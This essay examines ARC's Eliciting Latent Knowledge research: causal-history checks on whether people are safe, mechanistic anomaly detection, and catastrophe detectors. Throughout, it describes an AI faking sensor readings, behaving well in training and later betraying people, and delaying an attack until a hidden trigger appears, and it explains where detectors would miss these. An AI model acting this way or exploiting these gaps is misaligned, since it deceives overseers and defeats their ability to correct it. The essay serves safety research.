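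Suppose a developer tells a model to do only what it has permission to do. The model can explain what this means, but in tests it sometimes does more. That would support Yudkowsky and Bensinger's point that knowing what people meant is not enough, but it would not by itself show that "permission" contains an unsolved specification problem. The model might have understood the limit and ignored it, or the developer might have stated the limit vaguely and the model interpreted it in an unwelcome way. Only the second case would be an example of the difficulty critics see in the word "safe".

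## How "safe" and "human" could be checked without being defined

The strongest reply to the critics is that, in ARC's proposal, H₀ can judge a predicted day without defining "safe". H₀ relies on the reporter's answers, much as a parent decides whether to bring her son back to nursery by asking whether he ate, whether he slept, and how he got the scratch on his knee. The answers are usually enough for her to decide, though she has never written down a definition of a safe child. The recursion doesn't contain the word "safe" either, so M has no wording to exploit.

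"Human" is harder to handle this way. H₀ can look at a woman on a screen and feel sure that this is a person, but a strong optimizer could produce that feeling by other means. If H₀ asks "Is that a human?", the reporter has to classify what is on the screen, and the boundary of "human" then causes the same trouble as the boundary of "smile". Christiano and colleagues instead ask *why* the thing on camera looks like a human being who is well.

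### Why the picture looks normal

The causal history of an appearance is the chain of events that explains it. Someone who watches a predicted video of ordinary life assumes that M met people's needs and protected them, that they carried on with their lives, and that a working camera recorded them. Christiano and colleagues list ways this chain could break without changing the video. The data may never have come from the camera. The camera's light detectors may have failed, or the camera may work but be pointing at a moving picture of a person. The figures in the room may be automata, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers now controlling some of their neurons.

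A perfect detector of human beings would catch the moving picture and the automata, but it would pass the actors, who are human by anyone's definition. Nobody can say how many of a person's neurons a computer may control before that person stops being human, so the detector would have to set a limit, and M could stay just below it. H₀ doesn't need the limit if she asks why these people look well. The actors look well because someone trained them to, and the others because something is operating their neurons, and neither explanation is the one she had in mind.

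The fakes also have something in common, which is that somebody has to work to make them look normal. A living woman looks much the same on Tuesday as she did on Monday without anyone arranging it, whereas a screen can show anything at all. The argument can be put roughly in terms of probability:

P(looks like yesterday | she went on living) ≈ 1

P(looks like yesterday | it's a screen and nobody chose the picture) ≈ 0

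If it is a screen and the picture looks like yesterday, somebody almost certainly chose the picture. A predictor has to account for that choice to forecast the picture correctly, so the reporter has something to report. Similarly, the neurons could produce a much wider range of behaviour under outside control than usual, and they produce her normal behaviour only because whoever operates them is imitating her.

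Suppose someone kidnaps the woman and puts a doppelganger in her place. The reporter doesn't have to explain how the fake works. If H₀ asks why the person on camera looks like the one who was there yesterday, the reporter is allowed to answer that it happened by chance, but not that this is a normal person who hasn't changed much in a day. "By chance" would be a harmless answer to why Bob picked the number 7, but it is alarming here because faces don't match by chance. H₀ can therefore reject the plan without learning anything about the kidnapping.

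### Chairs and strawberries

A question about an object's history can have a clear answer even when a question about its identity does not. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, an AI models the world as constantly changing physical fields, in which nothing lasts the way a chair does. A person asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, because for her "it's the same chair" explains why the chair at 7:06 looks practically identical to the chair at 7:05. That explanation would be false if someone had swapped the chair for a carefully chosen duplicate at 7:05.

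Someone might instead have replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. This is a fast version of the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its parts one by one over many years. Whether the chair is still the same one may have no clear answer, but it is plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

A woman's body replaces many of its own molecules in a day. An AI that tracked every atom would see this but shouldn't raise an alarm, because "she went on living normally" refers to whatever normal living consists of, including processes she has never heard of. Similarly, when Bob answers "Paris" and Alice explains that he remembers it, her explanation refers to the usual mechanism of recall in his brain, even though neither of them knows how it works. The explanation is therefore false if a machine has replaced that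 mechanism.

The strawberry example takes the method furthest. A narrow reporter may say anything about whether a strawberry that an AI made from scratch is really a strawberry, but it may not say that someone picked it from a strawberry plant. The AI could get round this by making a plant first, with the correct DNA, and picking a strawberry from that. Now it is unclear whether the plant counts as a strawberry plant, so the owner asks where the plant came from. She can keep going back, from plant to seed to parent plant, until she reaches a plant that was growing before the AI did anything strange, and nobody has any doubt about that one. As a recursion:

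C₀ = strawberry plants that were growing before the AI acted

Cₙ₊₁ = plants that grew, in a way people understand, from a plant in Cₙ

People have to recognise a strawberry plant by sight only in the first line, where this is easy because nobody had yet tried to fake one. For people, C₀ would contain everyone alive before M acted, and the next line would keep the survivors and add anyone born to someone already included. Christiano and colleagues hope to establish in a similar way that human reflection is working correctly, which they contrast with trying to learn which patterns of atoms count as strawberries.

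Applying the words "in a way people understand" still requires some judgement. Christiano and colleagues say that the natural story about a strawberry plant is that it grew from a seed. But commercial growers mostly raise strawberry plants from runners, the long shoots that a parent plant sends out, so a strict rule about seeds would exclude most of the strawberries in the shops. Anyone who learned about runners would accept them at once. In vitro fertilisation is a human equivalent. It shocked many people at first, but now hardly anyone thinks it casts doubt on whether the child is human. In both cases people accept a new history by making an easy value judgement that the difference doesn't matter to them.

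### What the check may miss

The check can work even when people's theory is wrong. In the miasma example, the AI should blame miasma when a virus makes ten guests ill, but not when a terrorist poisons them. The two cases differ in causal history. The virus is the usual cause of such illness, which people wrongly call miasma, while the terrorist, like the moving picture, produces the same appearance by another route. The boundary is fuzzier than it was for the chair because people's idea of miasma has so little detail.

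Christiano and colleagues allow the check to miss the tiny machines that tipped Bob towards 7. They treat the machines like the detailed chemistry of his neurons, which Alice doesn't understand either. A machine could therefore pass the check if it affected only what H₀ would attribute to mood or whim, which is a serious problem for using the word "uncorrupted".

But the check doesn't require H₀ to reject everything she can't understand. M might save her from an engineered virus by a method that no human understands. Narrow elicitation can still distinguish this from a future in which everyone is dead but the camera shows happy people, even if she can't understand how either came about. H₀ needs a familiar explanation of how yesterday's woman became the woman who exists today, and of how today's woman came to appear on the screen, but she doesn't need to understand what M did to the virus.

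### When it is unclear whether people are well

All of this relies on the premise that once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. If that is true, every good future is a clear one, and M can avoid all unclear futures without losing anything of value. A clear future can still be bad, for example if it is clear that people are dead.

A commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification*, a post about whether any algorithm could reliably extend people's concepts to new cases, defended this way of planning. The commenter argued that to make sure nobody is burning in a volcano, an AI doesn't need to know, for every possible arrangement of molecules, whether it is a person. It can steer towards a future in which the question has an obvious answer. The argument is convincing for this example because nobody wants to be in a volcano.

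People do want some changes that make things unclear, though. Surgeons already treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes that stimulate parts of the brain, and a patient's hand may be steady only because the device is switched on. This is close to the last item on the list of fakes, a small computer acting on someone's neurons, but H₀ would still have no difficulty with it because the reporter would tell her about the device and she would know what it is for. Suppose instead that Bob, who is healthy, asks for an implant to take over his poor memory for facts. When he says "Paris", a machine has produced the word. People could reasonably disagree about whether Bob knows the capital of France and, after enough such implants, about whether Bob is still there. Yet nothing need have gone wrong, so the premise is false if taken literally.

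The strawberry example suggests a way to repair this, which is to ask why there is a machine in Bob's head. He requested it before anyone had touched his brain, so the history ends in a clear case, unlike that of a man whose brain somebody hollowed out overnight. Christiano and colleagues don't spell this out, but it fits their method. It requires a view about which requests count. Bob may have asked because his employer would otherwise have dismissed him. The reporter's answers can reveal this, but somebody has to decide whether it invalidates the request.

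Radical life extension is a problem mainly when the treatment leaves a person in a borderline state. A woman who lives for 400 years with replacement organs is clearly alive and well on each day of them. It may be unclear whether she is the same person as she was in her first century, but as with the chair, nobody has to answer that. Freezing is harder. Some people already arrange for a company to freeze their bodies at death, in the hope that somebody will be able to revive them, and it is unclear whether a well-preserved frozen body is a dead person or a patient. Something has certainly gone wrong in such a case, since the person was dying, but M didn't cause it, and the premise doesn't settle what M should do next. In the alternative future, where the body isn't frozen, the person is clearly dead. It would be absurd for M to prefer that future because it is clearer, but if M rejects both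 futures, it has no options left.

ARC's general answer to hard questions is to wait until people are wiser. For someone with a year to live, waiting for later generations to decide what freezing preserves is itself a decision, and it goes against what she wants.

People also disagree about risk and freedom, even when no facts are hidden and the case isn't borderline. Suppose H₀ compares two versions of herself, one from a world where M locked the door and one from a world where it didn't. The second may have gone climbing, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Everybody can accept that number and still disagree about whether she is "safe" if M lets her climb. As long as only her own life is at stake, H₀ settles the matter by picking the tomorrow she prefers, and her cautious neighbour can pick a different one. This is an advantage of having no definition, because a definition would have to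 favour one view.

Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that their account of a single person seems to apply almost word for word to an AI that represents a firm, a group of friends or a neighbourhood. This is harder to accept, because a group has no single H₀ to choose for it. Residents arguing over a curfew during an epidemic may have every fact they need and could put the matter to a vote, but the reporter's answers would not settle the moral questions of how to count the votes and what the majority may impose on the rest.

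Judging one day at a time can miss how risk accumulates. H₀ might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying for a day's climbing. If she climbs every day for a year, her chance of dying is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%, which she might never have accepted if she had considered the year as a whole. She can ask M about the whole year, but that is no longer the small local judgement that was supposed to be easy.

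### The world before the AI as a baseline

If we trace every strawberry back to plants that were growing before the AI acted, we make those plants the standard. This could look like a hidden claim that the world was good then.

Using the past to tell real things from fakes doesn't imply that the past was especially good. A bank clerk compares a signature with an old one without thinking the old one is especially fine. The date also has a practical justification, because before a powerful optimizer had done anything, hardly anything in the world existed in order to pass for a strawberry plant. H₀ can use the check only to find out whether the story she believes is true. An ordinary causal history doesn't make an outcome acceptable. A child's death from malaria in 2020 has an entirely ordinary causal history, and H₀ would still reject a plan that led to another such death.

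Presuming that old conditions are good makes the baseline more of a value judgement. Christiano and colleagues imagine a slightly altered atmosphere in which people seem fine but go wrong too gradually for an observer to notice. Since no question would expose this, they want the AI to keep people, where possible, in the kinds of conditions they are adapted to, and to treat similarity to their historical environment as a reason to expect good results. They do not trust whatever would have happened by default in the same way, because the default can include manipulation by others.

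For air, this is ordinary caution with almost no moral content, but for social conditions it involves a value judgement. People's historical environments included censorship and forced marriage, and in many of them it was normal for a girl to grow up believing that she must obey her husband. If only new influences have to be shown to be safe, her upbringing passes. A reformer and a traditionalist could agree about all the facts of her childhood and still disagree about whether it should pass. The value judgement is fairly modest, though, because Christiano and colleagues offer the baseline as a rule of thumb to follow where possible, and because later delegates can reject what they grew up with.

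The baseline also changes over time. Christiano and colleagues mean the world before *their* AI did anything crazy. For an AI built ten years later, the baseline would be a world that the first AI had already changed.

### Missing facts and unsettled judgements

H₀ may be unable to judge a plan because she lacks a fact, or because her concepts don't settle the case even when she has all the facts. A commenter on ARC's announcement of the report raised this difference. The commenter understood ARC to assume that in every case that matters there is a judgement people would make if they knew the facts, so the only problem left is getting them the facts. The commenter doubted that anyone can be in a state of "knowing all the facts", because there are many ways to inform a person, and in even mildly interesting cases they can lead her to different judgements.

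One could average over the different ways of informing her. The reader thought this was reasonable when people usually reach a few sensible answers. But sometimes people have views about how they want to process information, and would call a simple average biased. When their answers don't converge at all, the reader wanted the AI to notice that the question is beyond people's ability to judge and give their opinion little weight.

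Christiano answered that ARC only asks for an AI that avoids unambiguously bad answers. If a person could defensibly agree with the AI after some way of revealing the facts, the answer probably isn't unambiguously bad, and ARC is content with it. He accepted that even "Did the diamond stay in the room?" can be ambiguous, but considered this fairly different from asking how good an outcome is, which ELK never tries to answer. He asked for a concrete case in which people might judge either way, yet it would be catastrophic if the AI didn't give the "correct" judgement. He also granted many reasonable objections to ARC's account of why narrow answers might be enough.

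The reader replied that Christiano was in effect asking for a case where people sometimes make catastrophic judgements, and that such cases exist. Encountering them by chance might be tolerable, the reader argued, but optimization could push an AI's plans towards the limits of human judgement. Another participant thought the problem was real and that ARC was only postponing it. ELK also fails in cases where the order and manner of informing people make little difference, and this participant thought researchers could work on those first.

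Postponing the problem makes sense as a way to organise research, but it doesn't show that H₀ is safe when she relies on the answers. Suppose she asks whether Bob agreed to his implant. He skimmed a long form at the end of a tiring day and signed it. "Yes" and "no" are both defensible answers, so by Christiano's standard the reporter may give either. A search through a great many plans could favour those in which "yes" is barely defensible and Bob regrets the operation for the rest of his life. An honest reporter would answer factual questions about what Bob had read and how tired he was, but H₀ would have to think of asking them.

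### Rejecting whatever is unclear

ARC's premise suggests that H₀ could follow a simple rule and reject any plan that leaves it unclear whether people are all right. An invented example shows what we would lose by following this rule. M is considering 1,000 plans. Of these, 900 plainly go well, 60 look just as good on video but are secretly bad, and 40 lead to futures that people couldn't classify even if they knew everything.

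Without a reporter, H₀ sees 960 attractive videos. If M picked one at random, the chance of a bad one would be 60 in 960, or about 6%. M's search could do much worse because it selects for the highest score. With an honest reporter, H₀ finds and rejects the 60 if she asks the right questions. The rule also removes the 40, but she still has 900 plans to choose from and has given up very little.

Some years later, M is more inventive and half the population has implants like Bob's. Of the next 1,000 plans, 20 are plainly good, 60 are secretly bad and 920 are unclear. Of the 80 videos that look plainly good, 60 are fakes, so H₀ needs the reporter even more. The rule is as safe as before, since no bad plan gets through, but it leaves her with only 20 of the 1,000 plans.

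How much she loses depends on which 20 they are. Suppose each plan's usefulness were a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best of n plans would then score n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.999 for 900 plans and 0.952 for 20. She would give up about 5%, a small loss for the added safety. But usefulness may not be spread so evenly, and the 920 may include every plan that stops an engineered epidemic, or that keeps pace with a rival AI whose owners reject nothing. Christiano and colleagues' main priority is that people who choose a slow and careful path can stay competitive and don't become irrelevant. The rule serves that aim well if usefulness is spread evenly, but could defeat it if those crucial plans are all among the 920.

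M also can't avoid the problem by refusing everything. Doing nothing is also a plan, and a SmartVault that rejects every doubtful action lets the thief walk out with the diamond. *Implications of automated ontology identification* makes a related point about the reporter. If it only has to be safe, the task is trivial, because it can memorise its training examples and decline to answer anything else. To be useful, it must also get some new cases right.

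The post builds an argument on these two requirements. Suppose a method answers "yes" only when the true answer is yes, and always settles at least one case beyond its examples. One could add that case to the examples and run the method again. Repeating this would seem to eventually settle every question, including those that depend on what people value, even though the original examples contained only plain facts. It is hard to see where the information about values could have come from, and the post's writers take this as a reason to doubt that any such method exists, though they admit they have no formal proof. The commenter with the volcano replied that a method doesn't have to settle every question. The reporter could solve some hard cases, label the rest "ambiguous", and stop there.

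This reply is enough to defend ARC's position as long as the reporter can identify which cases are ambiguous, but the commenter acknowledged that there might be no test for that. A related post, *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, claims that plain factual examples cannot determine how a concept extends to very unfamiliar situations. People revise their concepts when they meet something new enough, and their values guide the revision. A system that only refuses unfamiliar cases doesn't need to predict the revision, but it does need to detect when one is due.

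In the discussion of the first post, one of its writers illustrates how hard that might be. A robot is to operate on a pet dog, and one possible plan turns the dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all work perfectly, but the molecules in every food on Earth now have the wrong handedness for it, so it starves within days. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would find nothing wrong even in an autopsy. Asking "Will the dog be able to eat?" would have exposed the plan, while asking "Is the dog healthy?" might not. Moving the dog across the room or turning it round is also a simple geometrical change, but a harmless one, and nobody would mind if the diamond in the vault became its own mirror image. The writer thinks a system could only know which changes are dangerous if it knew what people value about the dog.

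ARC's check does better here than a classifier of healthy dogs. The owner expects the dog to look well because the robot repaired what was wrong and left the rest alone. The mirrored dog looks well for a different reason, so if she asks about the reason, she can refuse the plan without knowing any chemistry. But the mirrored diamond has also been changed, so an owner who rejects every departure from the history she expected will refuse that plan too. To accept it, she has to decide for herself that she doesn't care about this particular difference.

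## Whether the check can be built

The owner of the mirrored dog could ask why it looked well and get an answer. When a plan is too complicated for people to follow, the answer exists only inside the AI that predicted the result. People can then check whether the plan is safe only if they can extract that answer from the AI's internal computation.

Christiano described ARC's preferred method, mechanistic anomaly detection, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). The method doesn't need a reporter that answers in words. Researchers explain why the model predicts a diamond on camera in cases where they know nobody has tampered with anything. When M proposes a new plan, they test whether the same explanation accounts for the new prediction, and they reject the plan if it doesn't.

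Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual measurements. Mark Xu, who developed mechanistic anomaly detection with Christiano, gave the example in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan of a factory that refuses to sell any widget several standard deviations from the average. A good fake diamond would pass that inspection because the footage of it looks normal. Mechanistic anomaly detection examines how the model arrived at its prediction.

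### Why the diamond usually appears

A predicted picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels must have the right values, several cameras must agree, and the stone must look the same from one frame to the next. Christiano wants to know why the finished model, which is a fixed calculation, produces this pattern from these inputs. Saying that it learned from real footage, in which diamonds behave this way, doesn't answer that question. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms stay in place, light bounces off them, and the cameras record the light.

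As with the swapped chair, this explanation fails if a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video, even if the fake is perfect down to the last atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but the theft was a large disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement. Christiano suggests that "not stealing the diamond" could simply mean acting so that the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason.

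ARC did not have a definition of "explanation" precise enough for a computer to run this test. It was looking for heuristic arguments, since it did not expect to prove from a complex model's weights that diamonds tend to persist. Heuristic arguments rely on plausible assumptions that a better argument can overturn, such as the assumption that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

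A real model's explanation would also have many parts, and some rare ones might involve tampering. Christiano considers a simple case with N separate reasons why the diamond can appear, which occur with probabilities p₁ to p_N. The researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but they have prepared the training data carefully enough to be confident that the bad ones account for at most a small fraction ε of the appearances. They call a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if

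Σ p_k (for k in S) ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ p_k (for all k)

For a new plan x, they then calculate

score(x) = the smallest share of the diamond's appearance that any plausibly good S explains

and reject x if the score is low.

Suppose that in training the diamond was there 90% of the time because no thief came, 9.7% because the lock held, 0.2% because an alarm scared the thief off, and 0.1% because someone had faked the footage. Let ε be 0.5%. Every plausibly good set must include the first two reasons but can leave out the alarm, the faking or both. If the new plan relies on the lock, every such set explains its success, so it passes. If it relies on faking, at least one set doesn't explain its success, so it fails, although nobody labelled faking as bad. Unfortunately, a plan that relies on the alarm fails too. Lowering ε to 0.15% would let the alarm plan pass, but the researchers would then have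 to be sure that less than 0.15% of their data was bad.

Christiano considers such false alarms mild and manageable. He worries more about good plans that work for a reason that never occurred in training.

### Defences nobody has seen before

If the diamond stayed safe during training because nobody tried to steal it, an AI that later stops a thief with a clever defence keeps it safe for a new reason. The detector may then flag the defence just as it would flag a hacked camera.

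David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, considers this a serious obstacle in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). He imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could group this with an ordinary quiet night and still exclude sensor tampering. His former colleagues agreed that such false alarms would probably happen, but expected them only in outlandish cases. He suspects that a slightly different type of drill would be enough to cause one. He also doubts that the disagreement is meaningful, since nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms one could count.

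Xu separates the problem into two cases. If new situations come from the same distribution as the training data, the detector can flag everything it hasn't seen before without raising many alarms. After a million harmless examples, it should meet something new only about once in a million cases, and more data would lower that rate further. If the world changes, the same strictness can cause false alarms. Xu considers an AI whose training ended on day 40, and which checks the date each day and plans to attack on day 50. The check gave the same result throughout training, so the detector should raise an alarm when the result changes. But by that standard, an AI trained before 2024 would also set off the alarm the first time it saw the year 2024.

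Filan proposed a case in which the devil appears and the AI can protect the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism from building a wall. Xu accepts any reason for the diamond being there, as long as it appears on camera for the normal reason. The detector should therefore ignore what kept the diamond safe and examine only how the safe diamond produced the camera image.

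Xu and Christiano hope to separate these two parts of the story by using more than one sensor. Suppose there is a diamond in half the training cases, and a camera and a scale each detect it. If the two readings were unrelated, both would be positive in a quarter of cases (0.5 × 0.5), but both are positive in half. Any acceptable explanation has to include the reason they agree, which is that a diamond causes both readings. Suppose each sensor also gives a false positive once in a thousand cases, independently of the other. Both will do so together only once in a million cases, so an explanation that must cover 99.9% of the pattern can leave that coincidence out. If M's plan works by tampering with both sensors, an acceptable explanation can account for each reading but not for their agreement, and the detector flags the plan. If M wins the chess game, the diamond is there and explains the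 agreement in the usual way.

In the interview, Xu says that the diamond always stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive. But people care what made someone happy, while the diamond's owner doesn't care what kept it in the room. Suppose M secretly gives a woman a drug that makes her cheerful. The camera shows a smile because she really is smiling, and the other sensor readings are consistent with it. The detector should pass this plan, since nobody has tampered with the sensors. To catch the drug, somebody would have to decide that her mood must also have come about in a normal way, while still allowing M to save her from a virus by a method no one has ever used. That decision can't come from the training data, because it depends on which causes of happiness people accept.

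The method may also be too lenient towards an AI that was never well-intentioned. If an AI behaved well in training only to gain power later, its eventual betrayal of people could be said to have the same reason. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" produces false alarms, while a broad one might include the betrayal. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed there had to be a line between the two.

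### Tampering that is only half done

ARC's answer to the nanobots, as Matolcsi reports it, relies on incomplete tampering usually being detectable. If M was really defending the diamond and we delete half of its actions, perhaps including the one that locked the door, the thief may succeed, and all the cameras will then show an empty pedestal. If M was faking the camera footage, deleting half of its actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing none. So we could use the predictor to check what would happen under many partial versions of a plan, and reject the plan if any version gives a contradictory picture.

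This would solve the nanobot problem, because half a nanobot defence fails coherently. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and might be useful in some cases. He also supports related experiments, known in the field as "getting the AI drunk", in which researchers add noise to an AI's internal activity to see whether signs of deception appear.

He objects, though, that nobody knows a principled way to delete part of a plan written in an AI's private language. ARC hoped that its heuristic arguments would help, but he never saw the connection, and the idea always seemed to him like a later addition to the research programme. He is less worried that there are exponentially many partial plans to try, and a simple count suggests he is right. If M needs a separate action to fake each of ten cameras, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 partial plans. Only two of them, faking every camera and faking none, give a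 consistent picture, so a random partial plan will almost always expose the tampering.

The count changes completely if one action fakes all ten cameras. For example, M could build another AI or hire people to do the tampering. The predicted picture is consistent whether or not M hires them. As a remedy, ARC proposes deleting parts of the explanation of why the plan works, such as the step "the hired people will fake the second camera". Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts like the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea whether the predicted picture would stay coherent if that fact were deleted.

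Delegation causes trouble for explanations in general. People expect food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, and they don't need to know where the food comes from. An explanation of M's success might similarly rely on M being competent and wanting the cameras to show a diamond, but this works equally well whether M protects the diamond or fakes the camera images.

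Matolcsi's remaining objection is that the thief may be tampering too. Suppose the thief attacks every camera and M defends them all. If we delete half of M's actions, the thief succeeds in tampering with half the cameras and the picture becomes contradictory, so the test rejects an AI that did everything right. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

### What an alarm is worth

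Suppose M considers a million actions, and 100 of them tamper with the sensors. A detector catches 99% of the tampering and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest actions. It flags 99 of the 100 tampering actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so just under 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real.

If M chose an action at random, this detector would still be very useful. Discarding everything it flags would remove 1% of the honest actions and leave 989,902 actions, one of them bad, so the chance of choosing a bad one would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 990,000. But M searches for the action with the highest score, so it may well choose the one bad action the detector missed.

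The false alarms may not be random either. Suppose 9,999 of the honest actions use a technology that was absent from training, and the detector flags exactly these honest actions. Its false-alarm rate is still 1%, but the owner has lost every new kind of defence. If she wants to keep some of them, somebody must review about 102 alarms for each real case of tampering. All the flagged actions are unusual, so the reviewer has to know which unusual features matter, and in cases like the mirrored dog that depends on what people value. For even half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

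### Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

The detector's problem so far has been that it flags too many differences, but it could also miss a real one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this possibility with a test for prime numbers. To check whether a number n is prime, the test raises a random smaller whole number a to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, and almost all other numbers fail.

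A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560, or 561 − 1. A prime passes for the simpler reason that its only prime factor is itself. A number can therefore pass for two quite different reasons, and the result doesn't show which.

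If someone used this test to search for a prime with a further property that was rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search could easily return a Carmichael number. Similarly, M might search for plans that lead to smiling faces and find one that tampers with the cameras, because its predictor gives the same answer for both kinds of plan and contains nothing that separates them. In a sense M wouldn't know that it was tampering, and ELK is defined only over what a model knows, so one might say that ELK hadn't failed. ARC still wants to prevent this, since an AI that disempowers humanity is no better for people if it does so unknowingly.

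Mathematicians have quick tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers. ARC knew of no case where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no known efficient test can tell them apart. But people used the simple test for a long time before they found the better ones in the 1970s, and an automatic method for improving it would have had to make that discovery itself. ARC guessed there was maybe a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

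If it is false, other approaches besides anomaly detection are in trouble. Rewarding a reporter for honesty can't work if there is no efficient procedure for the reporter to learn, and studying the model's internals can't reveal a difference that no efficient procedure can detect. ARC would have to rely on some other feature of tampering. One possibility is to build sensors that are harder to fool than the real task is to do. Another is to ensure that an AI can tamper only if it is trying to, and then detect that it is trying. ARC finds it frightening to rely on strong sensors alone, because the most capable AIs would in effect want to tamper and only the balance of physical power would stop them.

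"Prime" has an exact, undisputed definition, so a failure like this would have nothing to do with human values. Even if someone wrote a perfect definition of "safe", M's predictor might give no usable sign of whether a plan satisfied it. Part of the problem is therefore purely computational, and critics who think all of the difficulty is in defining the words overlook it.

### Experiments

In 2022, Christiano proposed several small test problems. In one, a robot moves around a grid that contains rocks and a diamond, which sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. The cameras detect only colour and the plate measures only weight. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the grid. A model learns to predict the sensor readings. The detector must distinguish cases where the diamond stayed in place from cases where diamond-coloured rocks are in front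 of the cameras and something of the right weight is on the plate.

Another of Christiano's problems uses backdoors. Researchers train a model to behave normally except when its input contains a hidden trigger, and a detector has to recognise when the trigger caused the output. The researchers know the right answer in every case, so they can easily tell whether a detector works. He expected the grid problem to be a fairly easy instance of ELK, because nothing about it makes a human simulator easier to learn than an honest reporter. Success on the grid problem would be weak evidence about the hard cases, unless the method should also extend to them.

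Language models allow somewhat more realistic tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports experiments on models that researchers deliberately gave odd habits. The experimenters trained detectors on the models' internal features to flag test cases that differed substantially from the training cases, comparing a large variety of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated the two kinds of case very well, but only on some tasks. The method shows some promise, but a detector that looks for substantial differences from training would also flag the nanobot defence. Good results on planted quirks don't show that it wouldn't flag harmless novelty.

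### Who says what a catastrophe is

During Matolcsi's last half year at ARC, most of the theoretical work assumed that researchers already had a catastrophe detector, a program C that reliably but slowly determines whether an action is catastrophic. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) describes how ARC wanted to use it. Suppose researchers only have enough computing power to run an AI and C on 10,000 inputs. If the AI causes a catastrophe on 1 input in 100,000, the test has about a 90% chance of finding none (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and the result will look the same as for an AI that causes one on 1 input in a trillion. ARC hopes to estimate such small probabilities from an explanation of how the AI works.

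This setup relies on an outside definition of "safe", because whatever C labels a catastrophe counts as one. ARC imagined building C from a weaker AI that people already trust, by giving it a very long time to think about each action. The detector's standard would then be whatever the trusted AI concludes after long deliberation, which is a kind of idealized reflection done by an AI instead of a human. The AI would also have to stay trustworthy while it thinks. Matolcsi remembers that there was a vague proposal for verifying this, but not what it was.

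In ARC's defence, building C requires specifying much less than what is good. People agree that coups and mass deaths are bad, and a detector for these would be valuable even if it didn't judge borderline cases. ARC also saw the assumption mainly as an intermediate step that it could drop later.

Matolcsi objects that even having a standard doesn't help much with the technical problem. ARC studied a simplified version in which a fast, untrusted AI does the same task as a slow, trusted one, and an anomaly is any case where their answers would differ. That definition is clear, but suppose the fast AI is a neural network that plays chess and the slow one is a program that searches every possible continuation. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching the network's activity to parts of that search, so he doesn't see how one could tell, without running the slow program,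 that the network has deliberately played a bad move.

Even a perfect C does not guarantee a useful estimate. A hostile AI might behave well until it sees the factors of a particular 617-digit number that nobody can yet factorise. Inputs that researchers make up in advance will almost certainly not contain those factors, so the estimated risk will be practically zero, even though someone will eventually have the computing power to find the factors.

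### ARC's plans in 2026

Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, replied to Matolcsi that false alarms in anomaly detection were among the objections that concerned him most. In his personal view, the best case for the work didn't depend on the full plan. He thought a formal theory of heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, and that anomaly detection was a way to test and refine the theory.

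In 2026, a researcher who had recently returned to ARC, very probably Christiano, answered some of Matolcsi's doubts more boldly. Matolcsi had worried that an explanation might have to accept some of a model's habits as brute facts, and that "it behaves well when asked" could be one of them. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens within a computation and to treat only facts about the outside world as brute. It should be able to work out from a chess program's internals how much losing its queen lowers its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. The researcher also agreed with Matolcsi that if M builds another AI, ARC's methods can't guarantee that the new one will be aligned. These replies make the plan for finding explanations more definite, but they leave open how a detector would tell the nanobots from a hacked camera.

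ARC published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of its updated plans. ARC would record each new piece of structure a model acquires during training and use these records to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. But that result holds on average over networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and according to the account, ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use learned structure.

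The account lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient. This is a mathematically well-defined function, possibly slow and impractical, that scores a model's outputs or perhaps states of the world. The pipeline therefore needs a specification of values as an input rather than producing one. The researcher favours something much like ARC's 2021 sketch. He says ARC has spent very little time on this recently, and he considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

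Anomaly detection is now marked "optional" on the same list. It could help supply the missing ingredient by ruling out worlds that only look good. However, the researcher says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. He says it is mostly on hold, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

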